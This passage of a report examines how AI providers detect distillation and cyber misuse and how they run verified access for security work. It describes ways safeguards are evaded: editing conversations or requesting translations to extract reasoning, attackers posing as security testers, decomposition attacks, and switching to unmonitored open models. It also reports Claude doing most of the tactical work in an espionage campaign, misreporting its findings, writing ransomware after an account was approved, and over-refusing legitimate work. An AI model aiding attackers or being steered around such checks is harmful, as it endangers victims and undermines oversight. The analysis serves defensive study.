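The ministry is right that distillation is a neutral technique, but that doesn't address the narrower accusation that companies used thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around a seller's ban. Anthropic, for its part, competes with the companies it accuses and supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. In its February post, it presents the campaigns as an argument for those restrictions. OpenAI and Google have similar commercial interests, and the advisory isn't fully independent because it draws on industry disclosures.

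The best outside evidence comes from Reuters, which reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. Many openly describe training on the outputs of American models. These documents make large-scale distillation by Chinese companies quite believable, but they don't establish the number of fraudulent accounts or how much the companies gained. One US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up, but two people who know the Chinese developers' work said it was one factor among several.

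### Making reasoning harder to extract

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that new methods cut the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 percent. It also reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of the start of an attack.

Several of the new measures work without Anthropic having to decide who is a distiller. API accounts opened after August 31, 2026 can't edit the record of a conversation with the newer Claude models. Such edits had been a way to trick a model into revealing its reasoning. Older models can't read the reasoning of newer ones. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organization that made the original request can use the reasoning. A reseller with 20,000 new accounts faces the same restriction on every one, so opening more accounts doesn't help.

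Anthropic has also trained classifiers to recognize extraction attempts, such as a request to translate Claude's earlier reasoning into another language. Accounts that keep trying get lower usage limits. Since September 24, Anthropic has charged customers for blocked requests if the safeguard that blocked them has a false positive rate below 0.1%. This makes repeated attempts expensive, but a legitimate customer can also pay for a request and get no answer, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) notes.

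Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the reduction of 90 to 99 percent is in "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers". Distillers can still train on ordinary answers and on summaries of the reasoning. In Anthropic's own test, the student that had only summaries lost fewer than nine percentage points. The count also can't include distillers that Anthropic has failed to recognize.

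These defenses required some developers to update their software, and Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic. Distillers are paying customers, so a provider that ignores the problem earns more in the short run. Anthropic wants other providers to adopt similar defenses because distillers can otherwise move to a less protected model.

### Customers who look like distillers

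Anthropic's February post gave no false positive rate for any of its detection tools. The figure of under 0.1% that Anthropic published in October is for the classifiers that block individual requests, so it doesn't show how often Anthropic bans the wrong account.

The share of blocked requests that are harmless depends heavily on the base rate. If one request in 1,000 is an attempt to extract reasoning, and the classifier catches every attempt with a false positive rate of 0.1%, about half of the requests it blocks will be harmless. That may be tolerable if the customer can rephrase and try again, but a single flag would be a poor basis for closing an account.

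Heavy users who test models are especially likely to resemble distillers. An evaluator may send the same few hundred questions to a model repeatedly and save every answer. Suppose a software company runs 200 test prompts after each of 20 product changes in a week. It would send 4,000 repetitive requests, about six times the average number per account in the February campaigns.

In November 2026, an anonymous user of the technology forum Hacker News wrote that Anthropic had accused their company of distillation and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. The user said that the company did not train models at all and that automated tests might have triggered the accusation. KIberblick, which reported the post, stresses that nothing in it is proven. The user didn't publish Anthropic's message, and Anthropic had not commented two days later.

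Commenters suggested another explanation, that someone had stolen the company's API key, the secret code its software uses to log in. Customers often expose keys by accident, such as in published code, and the provider then attributes the thief's requests to the key's owner. In that case, the behavioral detector would have correctly identified distillation, but the identity data would have led to the wrong company. KIberblick recommends that customers use separate keys for testing and for their products and log each key's activity, which would help them answer either kind of accusation.

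Some countermeasures make it hard for customers to discover that they were flagged by mistake. The advisory recommends that providers "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, for instance by making the reasoning shallower. Providers would not tell the suspects, because a distiller who knew could switch to another account. They would tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about any changes, but SecureWorld observes that a provider can do this only if it has correctly recognized the evaluator. An evaluator mistaken for a distiller would publish test results for a deliberately weakened model. An ordinary customer flagged by mistake would pay full price for worse answers and have no reason to appeal.

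### The privacy cost of comparing accounts

To find coordinated accounts, a provider has to compare what many customers write, when they write it and how they pay, though nearly all of them have done nothing wrong. The comparison can also connect accounts that a person wants to keep separate, such as one for work and one for private medical questions. Anthropic used metadata to trace DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers, who presumably didn't want to be identified.

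The objection is stronger when companies share their findings with each other. If one provider wrongly flags a customer, that customer could lose access to several services without learning which provider made the mistake. If the providers also send data to the authorities, a false match could lead to an investigation.

Anthropic says it shares "technical indicators" with other AI labs, cloud providers and authorities because no company can solve the problem alone. Distillers spread their requests over several labs and cloud platforms, so each provider sees only part of a campaign. Anthropic doesn't define "technical indicators", and sharing customers' prompts would intrude on them much more than sharing a list of network addresses from banned accounts. It also doesn't say how a customer could correct an error. The advisory calls for more sharing between companies too, but SecureWorld notes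 that the advisory doesn't specify who would organize it or what legal protection participants would have.

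## Finding cyber misuse among AI accounts

Someone who wants an AI model's help to break into a company's network may need only one account, whereas distillers open thousands because they need so many answers. Much of what the hacker asks for is also ordinary work for security testers, whom companies pay to scan their networks, exploit known flaws and look for weak passwords. Requests for help with such tasks are called *dual-use requests* because they can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes, and they can make a hacker's account look a lot like a tester's.

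### From a single request to an investigation

A provider can look for misuse by checking single requests, reviewing an account's history, or having a person investigate. A request classifier reads the prompt, and often the answer as the model writes it, and can stop the exchange before the user gets anything useful. But it has very little context. A request to list the computers on a network could come from an attacker or from the network's own administrator.

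An account's history gives more context than a single request. If the same customer lists the computers on a network, collects passwords from them and then copies a database, the combination is much more worrying than any one step. But the provider has to wait for the pattern to form, and by then the customer may have broken into something.

Human investigators can do more than automated checks. They can compare an account with what is known about hacking groups, search for other accounts under the same control, and warn the victims. But they are by far the slowest option. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day and a classifier flags 0.05% of them. Reviewing those 5,000 flags at ten minutes each would keep more than 100 people busy full time. A large provider therefore has to let software do most of the blocking without human review and save its investigators for the accounts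 that look most serious.

### What request classifiers cost

The best published figures for request classifiers come from Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about which content is permitted and which is forbidden. The rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model wrote example conversations of both kinds, and the researchers used these to train one classifier for prompts and another for answers. The answer classifier updates its score with every token and cuts off the answer if the score crosses a threshold.

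Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made this much cheaper. They replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads the prompt and the answer together, and they put a *probe* in front of it. The probe is a simple formula that estimates harmfulness from the numbers the model computes anyway while writing its answer, so it costs almost nothing to run. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines both scores:

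final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

| | 2025 prototype | 2025 improved version | 2026 successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals on Claude traffic | about 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 0.05% |
| Added computing cost | high | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Attacks used in the main test | over 3,000 hours of human attempts | automated attempts | over 1,700 hours of human attempts |
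| Subject of the test | chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | chemical weapons | chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |

The improved 2025 version blocked 95% of a set of attempts to get around Claude's safeguards, compared with 14% for Claude's training alone. In the 2026 test, people made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness.

Most of the refusals were probably mistakes, because requests for help with weapons are presumably rare. Some of the refused requests may have been harmful, though, so the refusal rates only approximate false positive rates.

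The drop from 0.38% to 0.05% also exaggerates the improvement. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations (about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000), whereas Cunningham and colleagues counted queries, and one conversation can contain many queries. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of production traffic, and by that comparison the new system cut refusals by about a third. The saving in computing power is more convincing, since the new system needed only 3.5% as much as the older one. The increase of about 1% in computing power reported in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* applies to traffic on Claude Opus 4.0. The same classifier would add a larger percentage to a model that needs less computing power.

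Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so a working chemist could meet far more refusals than average.

None of these tests covered hacking, and the results may not carry over to it. Very few people have a good reason to ask how to purify a restricted chemical, but security professionals break into computers as part of legitimate work. A classifier that caught hackers as reliably as these catch questions about weapons would probably refuse many more harmless requests. According to *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic uses real-time classifiers for hacking on its most capable models. These block activity such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, while security professionals can apply to a verification program for help with more ambiguous tasks. The paper doesn't give a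 refusal or detection rate for the hacking classifiers.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected spies using Claude Code, its tool that lets Claude write and run software. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

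The operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told Claude it was helping with defensive tests. The operators chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, which included mapping the victims' systems, finding flaws, writing code to exploit them, trying stolen passwords on other machines and sorting through the stolen data. In one example, Claude worked on a break-in for one to four hours, while a person spent only two to ten minutes on it.

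Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

Anthropic writes that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. It describes activity that would stand out in an account's history, though it doesn't identify the exact signal. At its peak, the campaign sent thousands of requests, several per second. Far more data went into Claude than text came out, which suggested that Claude was analyzing stolen files rather than writing explanations for a person to read. Individual tasks, however, could look legitimate on their own.

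During the ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. The report doesn't give the campaign's start date, so the group may have operated for days or months before the investigation began. Monitoring probably limited the damage, but it came too late for the organizations the group had already broken into.

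Outsiders can't verify much of Anthropic's account because the company doesn't name the victims or publish its evidence that the group worked for the Chinese state. But Anthropic had little reason to invent an incident in which its own product helped foreign spies, even if reporting it also publicizes the company's ability to catch them.

### Why a claimed profession is weak evidence

In this case the operators' declared identity was false, and nothing in a chat could have shown that. Anyone can easily claim to be a tester, and an attacker has at least as much reason to do so as a real tester does.

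A user's claim to be a security tester is only weak evidence of honesty. Suppose the odds that an account asking for help with break-ins belongs to an attacker are 1 to 99, and that 80% of honest testers mention their job while 50% of attackers pretend to have one. Multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio of 0.5 / 0.8, or 0.625, lowers them slightly, to about 1 to 158. If attackers learn that the claim helps and all start making it, the ratio becomes 1 / 0.8, or 1.25. The odds then rise to about 1 to 79, and an account that makes the claim is slightly more suspicious than one that doesn't mention a job.

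Even a true claim to work in security would not show that a test is legitimate. That depends on whether the system's owner has permitted it, and an employee of a real security firm can still attack a company that never hired the firm. A provider would need to know who the customer is, which system they are testing and whether its owner agreed.

GTG-1002's behavior was better evidence. Claude sorted stolen records by their value as intelligence, and a tester who wants to show a client where its defenses are weak has no obvious reason to do that. Creating a hidden account for later access is more ambiguous, since some testers do this to show that it is possible. Sorting the records was the clearest sign of misuse, but it happened only after the break-in had succeeded.

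### What 832 banned accounts had in common

Guru and colleagues looked for signs that distinguish the most dangerous attackers from the rest. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They extracted 13,873 actions from summaries of each account's activity and matched the actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalog of attackers' methods.

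They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points reflect the threat, including how clear the user's intent was, how skilled the user seemed and whether they tried to avoid detection. Another 35 reflect how much the model could contribute to the harm, and the last 30 reflect the actual or potential damage.

Three things that investigators often rely on turned out to reveal little about risk:

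- **Technical skill.** Its correlation with the rest of the score was r = 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring that number gives the share of the variation in risk that skill accounts for, which is about 8%.
- **Breadth of techniques.** The correlation was r = 0.27, or about 7% of the variation. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more than that.
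- **Choice of interface.** Accounts that used only the chat window, only the API or only coding tools had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles.

The last finding is a little surprising because the score gives extra points for using the API or Claude Code. If chat users still reached similar totals, they must have earned more points elsewhere. The study may also have included too few chat users to show a difference, since 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code.

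The strongest sign of high risk was *lateral movement*, moving from one computer in a victim's network to others. Only 54 accounts used Claude for this, and their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832 accounts. Most attackers instead used Claude for preparation, such as the 560 who had it help develop malware.

This result is plausible, but it partly follows from how the score is calculated. An attacker who is already moving through a victim's network tends to receive more points for damage, and Claude awards points for skill after reading the same prompts and commands that reveal the lateral movement. Anthropic's safety classifiers also contribute to the score. The researchers removed skill from the score before calculating its correlation with risk, but they don't report a similar correction for lateral movement. A better test would compare lateral movement with something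 measured separately, such as losses confirmed by the victims. Guru and colleagues describe the score as a measure of how concerning a case is, so it doesn't forecast whether an attack will succeed. They add its three parts so that an account can still score highly when, for example, nobody has identified a victim.

A more serious limitation is that Anthropic had already caught every account in the study. The researchers chose these 832 from a larger number of banned accounts because they had enough detail about each one. The study therefore can't provide a detection rate, which would require knowing how many malicious accounts Anthropic missed. It also can't provide a false positive rate, because it didn't examine any harmless accounts.

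Suppose a provider uses lateral movement as an alarm on a service with 1,000,000 harmless accounts, and one in 2,000 of those accounts belongs to a professional tester who uses the model to practice lateral movement. The alarm would flag 500 testers along with the 54 attackers, so about nine in ten flags would be wrong.

The selection could also hide useful signs of misuse. The median account in the study used a model for 16 attack techniques, which almost no ordinary customer does. The number of techniques might therefore be quite good for separating attackers from everyone else, even though it is poor for ranking attackers by risk. The study is more useful for deciding which suspicious accounts to investigate first than for finding them.

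Guru and colleagues also report that the share of banned accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They take this as evidence that attackers are doing more dangerous things with AI, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. If Anthropic became better at catching dangerous attackers, this share would rise even if the attackers hadn't changed.

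### The South Korean bank intrusions

All of this monitoring depends on the attacker using a provider that watches for misuse. A series of break-ins at South Korean financial institutions in late September and early October 2026 shows how easily an attacker can spread the work beyond one provider. The targets included Shinhan Bank, KB Kookmin Bank and Hana Bank. The security company CrowdStrike identified infrastructure behind the campaign and reported in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) that the attacker had stolen data. According to Avis (2026), in *Papers at the Front Door*, the stolen data covered roughly 68,000 people and came from seven firms.

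The attacker's main tool was ARTEX, an open-source program from China that uses AI agents to test networks for weaknesses. ARTEX needs a language model to direct it, and Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) quotes CrowdStrike's finding that the attacker used DeepSeek v4.1-flash, probably through a reseller. The attacker also ran Claude Code sessions with two other models, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6.

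News reports that call this an attack with Claude therefore need careful reading. Claude Code runs on the user's computer and can work with other companies' models, so a Claude Code session doesn't prove that Anthropic's own models received the requests. Bot Mutiny notes that the published findings don't establish which model ran the remaining sessions. Avis reports that the attacker asked Claude to help find Telegram groups where he could sell the stolen data. If that request reached Anthropic, that message alone was very strong evidence of crime.

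The mixture of tools made the campaign harder for any AI company to recognize. The company behind Grok could have seen only the Grok sessions, and the customer probably reached DeepSeek through the reseller. ARTEX runs on the attacker's machine, and no provider monitors its use.

CrowdStrike learned so much because the attacker left folders containing his Claude Code session histories open on the internet. It could read the kind of record that a provider keeps about an account, but for several models at once. *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the sessions and servers also contained personal details. These pointed to a 26-year-old in Guangdong province, but CrowdStrike could not confirm the link (Stanciuc, 2026, *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*).

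According to Avis, the attacker asked for a CV that presented him as a security researcher and listed the results of the campaign as experience. A provider that accepted a CV as proof of profession could have counted his crimes as a reason to trust him.

### Models that no provider monitors

The attacker could have avoided AI companies almost entirely. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) lists a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash among new open models, which anyone can download. GLM-5.3 is also downloadable, and Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* recorded about 410,000 downloads of it within 30 days. Someone who runs such a model on their own computer doesn't need an account, and the developer never sees their prompts. If the developer supplies a safety classifier with the model, the user can leave it off.

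At least one hacking group seems to be trying this. The South Korean security firm Genians found several indications that Kimsuky, a group linked to North Korea, had used and experimented with language models on its own machines. OECD's *North Korean Hacking Group Uses AI Tools to Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the group deployed local AI tools to automate its attacks. Genians' wording is more reliable, because the OECD page is an AI-generated summary of the firm's findings and its example of the models involved is GPT-4, which OpenAI does not offer for download.

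Monitoring by providers can still be worthwhile. GTG-1002 and most of the 832 banned accounts used Claude Code, and the bank attacker added Grok to his tools when he could have used only open ones. This suggests that attackers still find commercial services more convenient or more capable. A ban takes that advantage away, at least until they find another account. But if an attacker moves to a downloaded model, the provider can no longer observe the activity, and its count of malicious accounts falls although the attacks continue.

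The bank or agency under attack can still observe the attacker's behavior. A program that scans a network, tries stolen passwords and copies a database leaves traces in the victim's logs, whichever model directs it. Intrusion detection of the kind that Denning proposed in 1987 can be used without knowing whether the intruder is a person or an AI model, but it has to raise the alarm sooner when a model can do in hours what once took a team days.

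## Verified access to AI models for security work

An engineer protecting a network and a hacker trying to break into it can send an AI model the same request. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". The engineer wants to fix the flaws, while the hacker may have stolen the code and want to exploit them. A more accurate classifier couldn't tell these requests apart, because their text is identical. The provider needs information from outside the conversation, which OpenAI and Anthropic now try to get by verifying customers' identities.

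### The argument for access controls

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, makes the general case with an example from biology. A vaccine developer might need to know which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize, but the answer could also help someone design a virus that escapes immunity. A model would refuse to help design such a virus, so an attacker could break the request into ordinary-looking questions like this one and combine the answers. Researchers call this a decomposition attack. The GTG-1002 spies did something similar when they gave Claude tasks that looked legitimate individually.

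Wybitul proposes that models refuse such ambiguous questions unless the user has the right credential. Experts would first sort sensitive knowledge into categories and choose a credential for each. In his biology example, basic knowledge stays open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an ID check, and questions about viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. A classifier would check each answer as the model writes it. If the answer fell into a restricted category, the system would look up the user's credentials and continue or explain which credential was missing. When the classification was uncertain, the system could answer but keep a more detailed record for review.

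The case for verified access is simplest for questions that models already refuse. Legitimate users can verify themselves to get an answer, and those who don't are refused, as they are now. But attackers can also try to get verified, so the plan is safe only if the credential requirement stops nearly all of them. Wybitul accepts this condition.

Requiring verification for questions that models currently answer has a more obvious drawback. Wybitul estimates that restricting every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. He considers this acceptable because the restriction would make decomposition attacks harder. But it would affect some users much more than others. A microbiologist, for example, might have to get verified before asking almost anything about work.

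Security work fits the plan less well than biology does. The field has no credential comparable to a biosafety certificate that most honest security practitioners hold. A break-in test also needs the permission of the system's owner, which no general credential can establish. Attackers and testers use many of the same techniques throughout, so experts would struggle to find a category that only attackers need. Wybitul admits that some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of parts that harmless work also needs. The paper is a high-level proposal without experiments.

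A provider could also vet customers as banks do. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes how banks first establish who a customer is, then learn what that customer's normal activity looks like, and watch risky customers more closely. A provider that copied this would ask applicants what they planned to do and compare their later requests with the answer. This relies less on the initial credential, but the provider must be able to see the requests and recognize when they depart from the stated purpose. Such departures are hard to recognize when the customer is a *red team*, a group that attacks an organization's systems with the organization's permission, because the team's job is to behave like an attacker.

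### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI introduced ID checks in April 2025 for organizations that wanted to use its most advanced models through the API. These were general checks, unrelated to security work. Anthropic also had an early form of verified access, which exempted some users from the classifiers that guard against the most dangerous uses after employees had examined whether their organization was legitimate, followed Anthropic's policies and protected its own information.

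OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on February 5, 2026, together with GPT-5.3-Codex. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called GPT-5.3-Codex the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity on OpenAI's own scale of dangerous abilities (Fortune, 2026). Individuals could verify their identity automatically to get fewer refusals. Teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only program. Verified users still had to follow OpenAI's usage policies, which prohibit stealing data, creating malware and testing systems without permission.

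In April, OpenAI began expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also gave a small number of vetted users GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work. Wybitul had judged separate models for different users impractical, since a provider might have to maintain dozens. OpenAI needed only one extra model because it restricted a single field.

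The program became part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of cybersecurity products, and on August 10 it split into two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders a general model without the external safeguards that screen security requests. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security work, including GPT-5.6-Cyber. Organizations can apply for either tier, but individuals only for Blue.

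Blue has since become less useful for people who want the newest models. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards for Blue users and refuse less only with Red. An individual researcher who wants fewer refusals therefore has to use an older model, such as GPT-6 Sol. Daybreak is also off by default, so approved users have to switch it on. This is a sensible precaution, since they may not need a permissive model for all their work.

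### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's general models have deliberately strict safeguards that "block most cyber work", the company writes in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (October 6, 2026). It still intends the models to help with everyday tasks such as reviewing code and patching known flaws. The Cyber Verification Program relaxes the safeguards for approved users, and the expansion replaced its single level of access with three.

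| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Authorized break-in tests, developing exploits and attack tools | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
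| Target for review | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the evidence for each tier. An individual who wants Defense Access shows a physical government ID, may have to take a live selfie, and describes the work. An organization also gives its legal name, address and registration number.

Red Team Access requires evidence of the work itself. A company with its own red team has to prove that it runs a security program, for example with a current security certificate, and name the team and its leader. It must also prove the team's skill, for example with professional certifications or a redacted test report. A testing firm can qualify with a single item, such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE catalog, the public list of known software flaws. Anthropic warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. The attacker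 in the South Korean bank case wanted a CV that presented him as a security researcher, but that CV would not have met these requirements.

In-house teams must also confirm that someone with authority over the system approves every test in advance. Anthropic checks the organization but has to take its word that each target's owner has approved the test, which determines whether the test is legal. Verifying the organization's identity helps mainly because Anthropic then knows whom to hold responsible if the confirmation was false.

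The program forbids some acts in every tier, including mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a service until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also forbids any request with a stated malicious purpose, although a careful attacker would not state one.

### One request at three levels of access

Suppose a company learns that its remote-access server has a newly published flaw. An employee asks Claude Opus 5.5 to write a complete exploit, a program that uses the flaw to take control of the server.

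If the employee has no special access, a classifier will probably stop the answer. *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (van de Meer, 2026) lists exploit generation among Anthropic's examples of requests that trigger the classifier. The conversation then either pauses or switches to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, depending on the user's settings. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and may also refuse.

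If the employee has Defense Access, Claude should help confirm that the server is vulnerable, because that tier covers "vulnerability triage and validation". It might still refuse to write the complete exploit, since exploit development belongs to Red Team Access. The boundary is blurry because the most convincing way to confirm a flaw is often to exploit it. A Red Team Access user should get the exploit if the company has authorized the test. Claude should refuse any of the three users who asks for code to wipe every computer the exploit reaches.

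OpenAI published a real comparison of this kind. The prompt asked for a program to get past the permission checks of Keychain, Apple's password store, and decrypt the cookies saved by Chrome. A thief can use such cookies to get into someone's online accounts without a password. GPT-5.6 Sol refused with its standard safeguards and with Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber complied under Daybreak Red. The prompt gave no reason and didn't identify the Mac's owner, so the customer's approved status had to substitute for that context.

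Identity changes how suspicious a request has to look before the provider should refuse it. Suppose a provider refuses when the odds that it is helping an attacker exceed 1 to 20. For an exploit request from an unknown account, the odds might start at 1 to 100. A detail that is ten times as common among attackers as among legitimate users, such as a target with no apparent link to the user, raises them to 1 to 10, so the provider refuses. For a verified red team, the odds might start at 1 to 2,000, and the same detail raises them only to 1 to 200, so the provider answers. If the team then began sorting stolen records by their value to a spy, and this was 1,000 times as common among attackers, the odds would rise to 5 to 1, and the provider should refuse even if it has good reason to trust the customer's paperwork.

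The provider can notice the second signal only if it keeps monitoring use after approval. Anthropic therefore requires participants to let it retain their data, unless it has already exempted their organization. The program is largely unavailable on Amazon's Bedrock cloud platform because Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags. OpenAI doesn't automatically let Daybreak customers opt out of data retention either. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) notes that security specialists accept closer surveillance in return for fewer filters.

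That surveillance creates a particular risk in this field because the provider now stores many conversations about companies' unpatched flaws, which are very valuable to attackers. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit*, advises teams to involve their privacy and security officers before they apply. Anthropic plans to let eligible organizations keep the records in cloud storage they control, which would reduce this risk.

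### Wrongful blocks and wrongful answers

Helton encountered both kinds of error in April 2026. He asked Claude Code to find interesting patterns in some new settings for git hooks, scripts that run automatically at certain points while a programmer manages code. Claude Code blocked the request as "violative cyber content". He applied to the Cyber Verification Program, and a few days later Anthropic approved him for dual-use work. Anthropic told him that ransomware was still forbidden, but Claude Code then wrote ransomware for him.

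This is one person's test of an earlier version of the program, using Claude Opus 4.7. Helton doesn't report asking for ransomware before his approval, so the approval may have weakened the block or the block may never have worked. In either case, the failure was in the control on behavior, because Anthropic had apparently identified him correctly and nobody should have received ransomware. He also thought the verification "wasn't exactly robust", and Anthropic has since added more demanding checks for offensive work.

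Complaints about wrongful blocks continued. In September, a security classifier interrupted a session run by van de Meer, an independent researcher, though he hadn't planned any offensive work. He points out that the classifiers also read files, search results and other material the user didn't type. An engineer could therefore trigger one by opening a file that discusses an attack. He still supports the restrictions and says he would have worried more without them.

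Cornelißen reports that a developer asked Claude Code in November to look for simple security flaws in his own project. Claude found one that took a single line to fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. Anthropic's usage policy explicitly allows research on systems that the user owns, but a filter can't determine who owns a project. The developer finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open model hosted in the EU. In this case, Anthropic lost a legitimate user and could no longer monitor his work, while an attacker could use the same open model to get whatever the safeguard blocked.

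Customers who reach Claude through another company's product can have more trouble getting verified access. In a forum thread called *Cyber blocks*, a developer of security apps complained that most of their prompts failed in Cursor, a popular programming tool. Anthropic told the developer to apply through Cursor, which had no application process yet and planned to offer one to enterprise customers first.

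Individual complaints don't show how common wrongful blocks are. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models, but gave no numbers. The closest to systematic evidence is an internal OpenAI test of how often its models completed requests for advanced security work, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits.

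| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue made almost no difference in this test. It removes the external safeguards, but OpenAI had also trained the model to refuse, and verifying a customer doesn't change that training. Blue is mainly for defensive work, so a fair test of it would use requests to analyze malware or check a patch. The older security model completed just over half the requests, which fits researchers' complaints that it kept refusing their requests.

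These figures aren't false positive rates, because OpenAI wrote the requests itself and didn't separate those a defender should get help with from those nobody should. A model that answered everything would have scored 100%. A more useful test would send each tier requests from real, authorized projects, along with requests that the tier forbids, and report the errors on both.

Approved users still run into blocks. Anthropic warns participants to expect some blocks on work their tier allows, and OpenAI asks customers to contact support if it blocks a clearly defensive request. OpenAI's verification has also failed. After correcting a technical error, the company removed access from an unspecified number of individual Blue accounts and apologized. The account owners had to apply again, with no guarantee of approval.

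### Stolen and resold access

Approval makes an account more valuable to a thief, because whoever controls the account gets its relaxed safeguards. In an approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic says it has adjusted the safeguards on particular accounts.

Attackers usually steal accounts by phishing, in which a fake login page tricks the owner into typing a password. OpenAI now requires individual Daybreak users to have a hardware security key, a small device that holds a secret cryptographic key. When the user logs in, the website sends a random challenge and the device signs it. The signature also covers the website's address, so a signature collected by a fake page doesn't work on the real site. Existing users had until October 1, 2026 to comply.

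OpenAI rejects keys stored on a phone or in a password manager for this purpose, because the secret might be copied or synchronized to another device. This makes theft much harder, but a user who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently. A hardware key also protects only the login, so malicious software on the user's computer might still take over an open session.

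API keys work for anyone who copies them. Anthropic requires Defense Access customers to replace them at least every seven days. A key stolen at a random moment in a seven-day period will keep working for three and a half days on average. That is more than enough time for a break-in, which took Claude one to four hours during the GTG-1002 campaign.

From December 15, 2026, Defense Access will no longer permit such keys. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) describes the replacement, in which the customer's own login system confirms a program's identity and Anthropic issues the program a short-lived credential for limited purposes. A stolen credential would soon expire, but an attacker who kept control of the customer's computer could continue requesting new ones. This is presumably why Anthropic also requires customers in the higher tiers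 to control their devices and restrict outgoing network connections.

None of these measures stops an approved customer from selling access. The customer can log in with a genuine hardware key and pass along requests from anyone, as resellers already do with ordinary Claude accounts. OpenAI forbids resale and forwarding of Daybreak access, and Anthropic can expel customers who serve others without approval. To enforce these rules, the companies have to recognize resale from an account's behavior. An account that attacks the networks of 20 unrelated companies might belong to a reseller, or to a testing firm with 20 clients. Anthropic therefore requires firms to register each service they offer to clients, so that it can compare an account's behavior with the registered services.

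The limits of 75 and 25 users also restrict how far access can spread, like Google's device cap for student app developers. Every administrator counts toward the limit, and a customer who exceeds it loses access in every workspace until the number of users is back within the limit. But the limits don't cap how much work each person can do, so one dishonest user could run many AI agents at once.

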